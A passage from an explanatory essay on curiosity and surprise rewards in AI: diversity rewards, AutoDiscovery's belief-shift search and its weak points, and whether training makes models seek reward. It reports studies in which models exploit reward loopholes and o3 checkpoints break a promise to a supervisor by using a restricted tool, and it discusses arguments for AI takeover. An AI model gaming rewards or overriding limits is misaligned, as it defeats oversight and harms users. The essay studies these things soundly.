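The most frequent 1% of each model's content words made up 46% to 62% of word occurrences, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words.

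Even the model with the fewest rhymes used almost 3,800 different words in rhyming pairs. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can draw on a wide range of words but rarely do. A diversity reward could therefore make rare choices more likely without teaching the model new ones. But the study counted words and rhymes, so it could miss poems that express the same idea in different words.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026) kept a model's stories from becoming less varied without rewarding variety. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on criteria such as plot coherence. Every 100 training steps, the program introduces a new criterion and gives it half the total weight, so the model being trained has less time to exploit any one criterion.

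With this changing target, the entropy of the model's word choices ended at 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% for a model trained on a fixed list of criteria. The fixed-list model became more repetitive and put non-English text into some of its stories. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the changing-target model to the original 70.5% of the time. Because they judged one story against another, their preferences don't show whether the trained model's ideas vary from story to story.

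Motwani and colleagues also tried an exploration bonus based on Tuyls and colleagues' work. The bonus raised the score on one writing benchmark from 80.9 to 82.2, but on two others it lowered the win rate against the original model, from 69.3% to 48.9% and from 73.9% to 60.0%.

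## Does rewarding surprise lead to discoveries?

Some systems use a language model to search data for knowledge, and steer the search towards results that change the model's predictions. Their findings are statements that people can judge, and in some tests researchers can compare them with a known answer. Researchers can therefore measure how often a surprising result is also new, useful or true.

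### Searching a dataset for surprises

The main example is AutoDiscovery, originally called AutoDS, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave the system a dataset and a budget of 500 hypotheses, but no research question. The system handles each hypothesis in four steps.

1. A language model proposes an analysis of the data and a hypothesis that predicts its result.
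2. The program shows the model only the hypothesis, asks 30 times whether it is true, and counts the "true" answers, k₁.
3. The model writes Python code for the analysis, the program runs it, and the model reviews the output.
4. The program asks the same question 30 more times with the results in the prompt, and counts the "true" answers again, k₂.

The model's belief in the hypothesis, before and after, is then

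belief before = (1 + k₁) / 32

belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / 62

The reward is 1 if the belief in the hypothesis crosses 50%, or moves onto or off exactly 50%, and 0 otherwise. If the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis, its belief is 78%. If it then answers "true" three times after the analysis, the belief falls to 45% and the reward is 1. With nine "true" answers, the belief falls only to 55% and the reward is 0. The paper also calculates the divergence between the two beliefs, which is the information gain of earlier sections, but the search uses only the 0-or-1 reward.

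The second formula includes the first 30 answers because the later answers alone don't reflect the model's original belief. GPT-4o's first answers put its belief that health strongly predicts lifespan at 0.96. After it was given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers put that belief at 0.51, which is close to neutral. Combining both sets of answers gives 0.74.

Each new hypothesis builds on a chain of earlier ones, so the hypotheses form a tree. The program chooses which branch to extend by a score:

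score = (surprises in the branch / visits to it) + C · √(2 · ln(visits to its parent) / visits to it)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours neglected ones, with C setting the balance.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler search methods, and came first on 17 of them. Every method used the same reward, so the comparison shows only that the tree search is good at finding results that score as surprising with GPT-4o. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, always extending the branch with the highest reward worked equally well.

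### What people made of the surprises

The researchers also ran the tree search with three other rewards, based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field then judged 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, with three people judging each one. The table shows their average ratings, from 0 to 1.

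| Reward that steered the search | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief predicted human surprise far better than prompting the model for a judgment. But people rated the hypotheses found this way as no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings are equally consistent with surprise and usefulness being largely unrelated.

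The paper describes the first figure as two-thirds of discoveries surprising domain experts, which overstates the result. The raters came from an online recruitment service, and some knew little about the dataset. They judged how likely each hypothesis was to be true but weren't asked about surprise, so a rater presumably counted as surprised when the analysis contradicted their belief. If so, a faulty analysis that reached a false conclusion would also count as surprising to a well-informed rater. The overall figure of 0.67 also can't be an average of the figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62), because it is higher than all three.

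### Cheap ways to change a model's mind

A coding error can make a true hypothesis look false, which then shifts the model's belief away from the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues checked this risk most directly. Annotators from their own team examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98.6% valid and 98.0% of the implementations faithful to the plan. The annotators worked from the plan, the analysis and a review summary, so they could have missed an error not mentioned in any of these.

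Even rare errors matter when the search selects for surprise. Suppose 10 of 500 experiments contain an error, and 8 of these produce a surprise, as do one in five of the sound experiments. The flawed experiments then make up 2% of all experiments but 7.5% of the surprises, and the tree search returns to the branches where they occurred.

Other discovery agents make such mistakes more often. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) sorted the failures of an agent built on a small Gemini model by type. On one of two benchmarks, the agent most often failed by making claims that its own data did not support, including misread or made-up results.

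Chance patterns in the data are another easy source of surprise. If a program tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will pass by luck. A real effect can also go undetected in a small dataset. One of the paper's example analyses uses data from 80 brain donors, and in a sample of that size a true correlation of 0.2 would fail the usual test more than half the time. A model that correctly believed in the correlation could then abandon that belief and earn the reward. In AutoDiscovery's results, surprises came more often from the model abandoning a hypothesis than from accepting one.

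Agarwal and colleagues do not describe correcting for testing hundreds of hypotheses on the same data, or repeating the findings on data kept out of the search. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that autonomous AI scientists worsen the old problem of adjusting an analysis until it reaches significance. By contrast, *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system whose stricter testing rejects spurious hypotheses that rival methods accept. Experts still rated 88% of its hypotheses on one persuasion task as novel.

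A fact can also surprise the model just because the model's prior belief was poor. In the human ratings, which test for this, about a third of the model's surprises were not surprising to people. The paper lists this mismatch as a limitation and suggests letting the model consult published research first.

Randomness in the model's own answers can even trigger the original reward. If the model answers "true" or "false" at random with equal probability, both before and after an analysis, the rule registers a surprise about 35% of the time. This is the worst case, but it shows that the noisy-television problem can arise in the measurement of surprise itself. A February 2026 revision reduces the reward for such accidental surprises by making it proportional to the size of the shift in the model's answers. It also lets the model choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely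 true".

### A model that never gets bored

Schmidhuber's curious agent gets less reward for revisiting what it has learned because its world model improves. AutoDiscovery's model, however, gave its initial beliefs about each hypothesis without seeing earlier findings, so a finding that followed from five earlier ones could count as just as surprising as the first.

In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its belief. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from 85.1 to 53.3. The researchers call the difference, about 37%, spurious surprise. The earlier findings removed more than half of the original surprises but also misled the model into some new ones, so 37% is the net reduction.

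Experts in neuroscience and social science saw the same problem less often. They agreed that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so these may not have been real surprises.

The obvious fix, rewarding only findings that still surprise the model after it has seen the earlier ones, made almost no difference on its own to the number of such findings. The reward influenced which branch the program extended, but the program still picked at random among the hypotheses queued on that branch.

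The researchers therefore changed that choice as well. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier findings alone shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, prefers hypotheses unlike those already tested, and removes near-duplicates during the search. It found 30.6% more of the remaining surprises than the original search. When the original search also removed near-duplicates, the gain was only 13.4%, so removing them accounts for much of the improvement. The study counted surprises to the model, so it doesn't show whether more of the findings were true.

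### AutoDiscovery in use and against rivals

Ai2 opened a hosted version to researchers in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May, and several of the system's social science findings had appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. In breast cancer data, the system found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than chance would predict. The model's belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the oncologists who supplied the data found the signal striking. However, a starting belief of 0.50 means only that the model rated the hypothesis as equally likely to be true or false, which doesn't show that the finding was new to science.

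Outside tests have been less favourable. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared five systems on 40 datasets, using a language model to score each claim for how well the evidence supported it and how much it added to a basic analysis. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 36 (9.3%) scored well on both, compared with 47 of 381 (12.3%) for a plain coding agent with no curiosity signal and 64 of 261 (24.5%) for the researchers' own system.

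The difference between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent is small enough to be due to chance. Each system could also run code only 40 times per dataset, which limits how much a tree search can explore. Still, the test showed no sign that rewarding surprise helped. AutoDiscovery's claims added slightly more to the basic analysis than the plain agent's did, but they had weaker support.

One of the datasets concerns whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. AutoDiscovery's most surprising result was that the data did not support a U-shaped relation between a name's femininity and property damage. The model's belief in this relation fell from 0.73 to 0.26, so the system earned its highest reward by proposing a doubtful hypothesis, rating it likely and then refuting it. Chen and colleagues' system instead traced the apparent link between names and deaths to the 1960s, when all hurricanes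 had female names and several were catastrophic.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) uses a benchmark of 15 artificial datasets containing 351 hidden causal effects. Because these effects are known in advance, the benchmark doesn't rely on judges' opinions about evidence. Instead, a program tests each proposed effect by intervening in the simulation that generated the data. All the systems in the table used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

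| System | Proposed effects that were correct | Hidden effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% |
| AutoDiscovery | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 31% | 39% |
| HypAgent, the paper's own system | 47% | 51% |

About four in five of AutoDiscovery's proposals failed. Every dataset had at least a million rows, so flukes in small samples can't explain this. The paper suggests that the reward may be part of the cause, since the search can spend more effort on an unexpected correlation than on a real but unsurprising cause. The test is also demanding, because a claim must give the effect's size to within 10%, and AutoDiscovery was not built to make causal claims of that kind.

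HypAgent, which has no surprise reward, subtracts what each accepted finding explains and then searches the remainder. This should make it less likely to find the same thing twice, like the model with access to earlier results. Removing the subtraction step increased duplicates by 69%.

### Theories, goals and phone screens

Other systems apply curiosity to a world where the agent can act. In *WorldLLM* (2025), a language model proposes theories of a text-based world, and a curious agent seeks the observations that those theories predict worst. Suppose the current theory is that watering makes any seed grow. The agent gets the most reward for finding a seed that doesn't grow when watered, and the model can then revise the theory to predict such failures, so that they are no longer surprising.

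This gives the system the boredom that AutoDiscovery originally lacked, although seeds that failed at random would still act as a noisy television.

*MAGELLAN* (2025) uses learning progress instead. Its agent has too many goals, each described in language, to practise every one often enough to measure improvement. The system predicts the agent's progress, using the agent's language model to recognise which goals are related. If the agent is getting better at growing carrots, for example, the system can infer that growing potatoes is worth trying. Earlier methods either struggled with so many goals or needed experts to sort them into categories. Using these predictions to choose what to practise, the agent mastered every goal in the set.

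Such predictions could be wrong when goals sound alike but differ in difficulty, because success at one could make the agent overestimate its chance of achieving the other. Practising the second goal would provide the evidence to correct that estimate.

Curiosity can also guide an agent without being a reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a phone assistant that predicts the next screen and measures how much its description of that screen changes once it sees the real one. When the changes for an app add up to more than a set threshold, the assistant looks up the app's documentation, source code and records of past attempts, and writes itself a short guide.

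On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the guides raised the success rate of one version of the assistant from 63.0% to 69.0%. The best version, which used GPT-5, reached 88.8%. An app with an unpredictable news feed might trigger a needless search for documentation, but the assistant would gain nothing by continuing to watch the feed.

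## Would an AI trained to be curious care about understanding?

When people hope for a curious AI, they usually have in mind one that wants to understand the world. The failures described so far suggest an argument that a curiosity reward would not produce one:

1. What people value in curiosity is understanding.
2. A training program can pay only for something it can compute, so it pays for a stand-in such as prediction error, novelty or information gain.
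3. The stand-in can be high where there is little to understand.
4. A strong optimiser goes wherever the stand-in costs least to obtain.
5. A capable AI trained this way will therefore collect cheap surprises instead of seeking understanding.

The first step is about what people value on reflection, so the fact that they sometimes spend their time on noise doesn't refute it. The second step allows for better stand-ins for understanding. A designer could let an agent explore and then reward it for answering questions it had not seen, as in the surprise test that ended the potion game. Watching static would not help an agent pass. But the test would cover only the questions its designer thought of, and if a person or another model graded the agent's explanations, an explanation that only sounded right could get full marks.

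The third step holds for the rewards in common use. Even exact information gain, which noise cannot inflate, may reward reading a wall of random bits more than running a useful experiment. But this pattern doesn't prove that every possible stand-in reward fails.

The fourth step is ambiguous because the optimiser could be training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, or the trained agent, if it plans ahead to get something it wants. There is plenty of evidence about training. In the 2026 paper *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes, one of them a flawed proxy metric, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Similarly, the model that padded correct answers to earn a diversity reward need not have wanted variety or known how the program scored it. The argument's conclusion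 is about what the AI itself would pursue, which is much harder to establish.

### Does the agent want its bonus?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that training on a reward does not generally produce an agent that wants the reward. In the training methods the essay considers, reward only adjusts the network after the agent has acted, by strengthening the computations that led to the reward.

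Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This training strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later find out that the button causes the reward, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular motive to seize it. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their goal.

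In slides for a 2026 philosophy talk, de Font Reaulx describes two demands that theories place on reward: it should be a signal simple enough to drive learning, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner claims that a signal can drive learning without being the agent's goal.

By this reasoning, an agent that earned a learning-progress reward by taking machines apart might come to care about machines, or about taking things apart, and be indifferent to its own prediction error. It could ignore a noisy television even though watching it would score highly under some other reward. But it would not necessarily care about understanding either, because its goals would depend on which computations happened to lead to reward.

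The agents that stayed at the television don't refute Turner's argument, because they encountered the television during training and were rewarded for pressing its button. Turner accepts that an agent that stumbles on its reward button early in training will learn to press it, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. This advice is hard to follow for curious agents, because a designer can lock away a single reward button, but an agent rewarded for prediction error can get reward by failing to predict leaves, coins or its own motors.

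Unlike trained agents, the ideal agents that chose static over a maze want the quantity they maximise by definition, because their designers wrote it directly into them. Turner agrees that AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process leads towards AIXI. If he is right, the proofs about surprise-seekers apply to a trained agent only if it has learned to plan for its bonus.

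### When training teaches a model to seek reward

That is more likely with language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward, which the robot could not have had. Turner acknowledged in a 2025 addition to the essay that he had missed this in his original reasoning.

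*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its output, rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this, because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards the task.

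The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. After this training, each copy promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

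The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) defines the measure as a difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of a behaviour if the grader is said to reward it) − (rate if the grader is said to reward its opposite)

The models were saved copies from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had read that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early copy broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points.

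A wider test used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

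This is strong evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks will score well. It doesn't settle what the model ultimately wants, because the definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible.

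The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The amount or type of training could explain the difference. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an intermediate case, where models trained on exploitable tasks behaved as if they sought apparent success, but perhaps only on tasks like those in their training.

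None of these experiments used a curiosity bonus. A model might find such a bonus harder to infer than a grader's preferences, since nothing in a mathematics problem indicates that the training program also scores novelty. But a model that had read about diversity rewards might guess that it does, and would then have a reason to write strange text whenever it expected strangeness to be rewarded.

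### Which habits spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how training can amplify a trait that the reward does not target. Its simplest setting has a fixed set of possible answers, each with a trait score s. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by exactly

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

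This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 20% of a model's answers end by raising a further question (s = 1) and the rest do not (s = 0). If a training step makes the answers with questions 1.5 times as likely, the others must become 0.875 times as likely for the total to stay at 100%. The covariance between s and these multipliers is 0.1, so the share of answers that end with a question rises by 0.1, from 20% to 30%.

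The equation is only bookkeeping, but it shows that training can spread a trait without targeting it, as long as the trait occurs in answers that become more likely. An agent trained with a curiosity bonus could acquire a habit of investigating what it can't explain, or a habit of working out what triggers the bonus. As long as both habits lead to the same behaviour in training, the bonus doesn't favour the first. Noise would make the behaviours differ, but the bonus would then reward the second habit.

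Training on varied tasks may favour strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment, because every task reinforces a general strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes such pressures mathematically. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours general strategies such as seeking reward.

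Curiosity is also a general strategy, because looking into whatever one doesn't understand helps in a maze, a laboratory and a library. The same pressure could therefore spread real curiosity wherever being curious raises the task reward. This may be a better route to a curious AI than a bonus for curiosity, because the agent would have to learn something useful to earn reward. But its curiosity might extend only as far as the tasks made it useful.

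### Curiosity taken over from human text

A language model might be curious because of its initial training to predict text, even without a curiosity bonus. People wrote much of that text because they wanted to find something out. To continue a physicist's notebook convincingly, the model needs some representation of what the physicist would ask next.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats a model's motivations as internal features that the model uses to simulate a character. These features describe the writer more than the situation, so they stay partly the same across tasks. If curiosity were one of them, reinforcement learning could strengthen a curiosity that the model had already learned from human writing.

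No study cited here directly tests whether models absorb curiosity in this way, but two results make it more plausible. Højmark and colleagues changed how often a model kept its promises just by training it on documents, although those documents changed its beliefs about rewards and may not have changed its character. OpenAI reports that mixing a small amount of data on good traits into a model's reinforcement learning made it more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. The improvement extended to subjects and tasks that the training had not covered, which suggests that traits can generalise and that curiosity might too.

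Models' choices about what to learn are less encouraging. GPT-5 has presumably read a great deal by and about curious people, and it can write about curiosity, yet it mostly repeated a single recipe in the potion game. It had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result can't show whether reading that text failed to make it curious or reinforcement learning removed its curiosity. Testing the same model on this game before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations.

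If a model absorbed curiosity from human writing, it would also absorb human weaknesses, such as the urge to see the next random picture. But it might also learn which facts matter, because people write mostly about questions that they or their readers found worth asking, and rarely about unpredictable but trivial facts such as the order of the cards in a shuffled pack. No exploration bonus supplies this sense of what matters, which is difficult to compute from prediction errors.

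### What surprise is for

Animals are much like curious agents in this respect, since evolution could also reward them only through signals their brains can detect. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) argues that the signal behind curiosity is surprise, but that curiosity aims at gaining knowledge. Similarly, the neurons behind thirst respond to the concentration of ions in the forebrain, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. A signal can fail to match the need it serves, as happens in some diseases, but that doesn't make the signal itself the function.

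If Nagel is right, the second step of the argument does not lead to the fifth by itself. A creature can be driven by a proxy for knowledge and still gain knowledge, as long as the two go together in its environment. Nagel describes an experiment by Michael Renner in which rats had to escape from a noisy remote-controlled car. Only those raised among wooden toys and tunnels escaped through a cardboard ramp within three minutes. Nobody had rewarded them for exploring the toys, but what they had learned was useful in a new situation.

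Nagel also asks why animals don't get stuck on noise as artificial agents do. One answer is that animals rarely have an easy way to produce random events. An AI with a computer can easily generate random numbers, so it would lack this protection.

Another answer is that some surprises lead to more surprises. In a study by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, people waited beside a box of trick pens. Pens with green stickers were safe, those with red stickers gave a mild electric shock, and those with yellow stickers could be either kind. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green ones and 1.0 red ones. Clicking a yellow pen reveals something lasting about that pen, which creates an expectation that later events might violate, whereas a coin toss reveals nothing lasting about the coin. An agent that plans for long-run surprise should therefore prefer the pens, although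 enough coin tosses could still produce more surprise in total.

Nagel's account also depends on an ordinary sense of "surprise" that differs from surprisal. For Nagel, static is unsurprising because the viewer has no expectation about which pattern comes next, whereas by the formula its surprisal is as high as it can be. A designer could try to capture the ordinary sense by subtracting the surprisal the agent expected:

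violated expectation = surprisal − expected surprisal

With ten equally likely channels, surprisal minus expected surprisal is 3.32 − 3.32 = 0 bits for every press, so the television gives the agent no reward. But a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an expected surprisal of 0.47 bits, and each tail has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, which is 2.85 more than expected. If the agent is rewarded for this excess and not penalized for the shortfall on heads, it receives an average of about 0.29 bits per toss for as long as it keeps tossing. Penalizing the shortfall removes this reward, but it also makes the average reward zero for anything the agent predicts with accurate probabilities. Nagel concedes that people, too, sometimes get stuck flipping channels.

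### Grains of sand

Even perfectly reliable information can fall short of understanding. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone at the beach who counts the grains in a handful of sand. The count is a truth nobody knew before, but most people would see no value in knowing it. Sosa concludes that wanting the truth can't mean wanting truths of every kind, because a truth matters to us only if we have some interest in the question it answers.

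Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. Some reply that the count has value, but so little that almost anything else outweighs it. Nick Treanor objects that the number or length of true sentences is a poor measure of how much truth someone has, so learning a trivial fact may mean learning less.

However, trivial facts can contain many bits of information, as with the wall of random bits. If an agent thinks the handful is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 1 to 100,000, learning the count gives it 16.6 bits. If it thinks two explanations of the tides are equally likely, learning which is correct gives it only one bit.

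The cause of the tides helps to predict tides on every coast, while the number of grains helps to predict almost nothing else. Nagel similarly contrasts a memorised route, which serves one journey, with a map, which works from any starting point and for goals that its maker didn't have in mind. A better reward would depend on how much a new fact improves predictions about other things, so it would be close to zero for the grain count.

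An AI that cared about understanding would also have to ignore false answers. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has said that acquiring a belief that answers the question satisfies curiosity. Nagel objects that a false belief can do that as well as a true one, and therefore defines curiosity's target as knowledge, since one can know only what is true. An agent rewarded for becoming certain could stop at the first false answer it was confident in, or use a delusion box to make every question look answered.

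Even accurate, far-reaching predictions may not be worth having. A theory of how dust settles could improve billions of predictions that nobody needs, while a geologist might have good reason to count grains of sand. Carruthers holds that people become curious only about things that seem relevant to their goals or values. Nagel doubts this, since the people who clicked the pens had no evident interest in them, and octopuses play with plastic toys that are of no use to them. Nagel is probably right about what triggers curiosity. But something like Carruthers's condition seems necessary to tell important understanding from unimportant, and none of the curiosity rewards in the earlier sections includes such a condition.

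### The case for a maximally curious AI

In 2023, around the launch of the AI company xAI, Elon Musk proposed building a "maximally curious", truth-seeking AI as the safest kind. He argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

"Truth-seeking" can mean giving people accurate answers or wanting to discover things, and an AI could do either without the other. The argument that a truth-seeking AI would be safe depends on the AI wanting to discover things, finding people interesting, and protecting what interests it.

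Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reply to Musk in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They object that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal, such as caring about the truth. They add that even an AI that cared about the truth would probably destroy humanity as a side effect, because keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to turn matter into knowledge. The writer Scott Alexander made a related point in 2023, that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm them.

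The evidence supports part of the first objection. OpenAI found that training can make models more truthful on many tests, so developers have some influence over a model's traits. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model would also score well on alignment tests, which means good scores can't show that a model cares about truth.

Whether people would interest a curious AI depends on what it seeks. If it seeks surprisal, random static might interest it as much as people do. If it seeks novelty, each person becomes less interesting with every meeting. An AI that seeks information or learning progress would find people rewarding for longer, since they are complicated and keep changing. Nagel's lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise* (2023) suggests that curious people may use conversation to find out what others know, and an AI could have the same reason to keep people talking.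 That reason would weaken as the AI learned what they had to tell it, or as its learning progress stalled.

Yudkowsky and Soares's efficiency argument also assumes that the AI wants as much knowledge as possible about anything at all. An AI with that aim would always have some other use for the matter and energy that people need. The argument is weaker for an AI whose curiosity is limited or is about human history in particular. Such an AI might also preserve people because they are irreplaceable evidence and it can't yet know what it will want to ask them.

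That is probably the best version of Musk's case, but it gives an AI a reason to protect people only as specimens or sources of information. A small population might be enough for that, and some of the most informative experiments on people are ones they would refuse. Wanting to understand people does not imply wanting their lives to go well, just as a historian can understand a famine without wishing to end it. To be safe because it cared about people, an AI would need that concern in addition to its curiosity.
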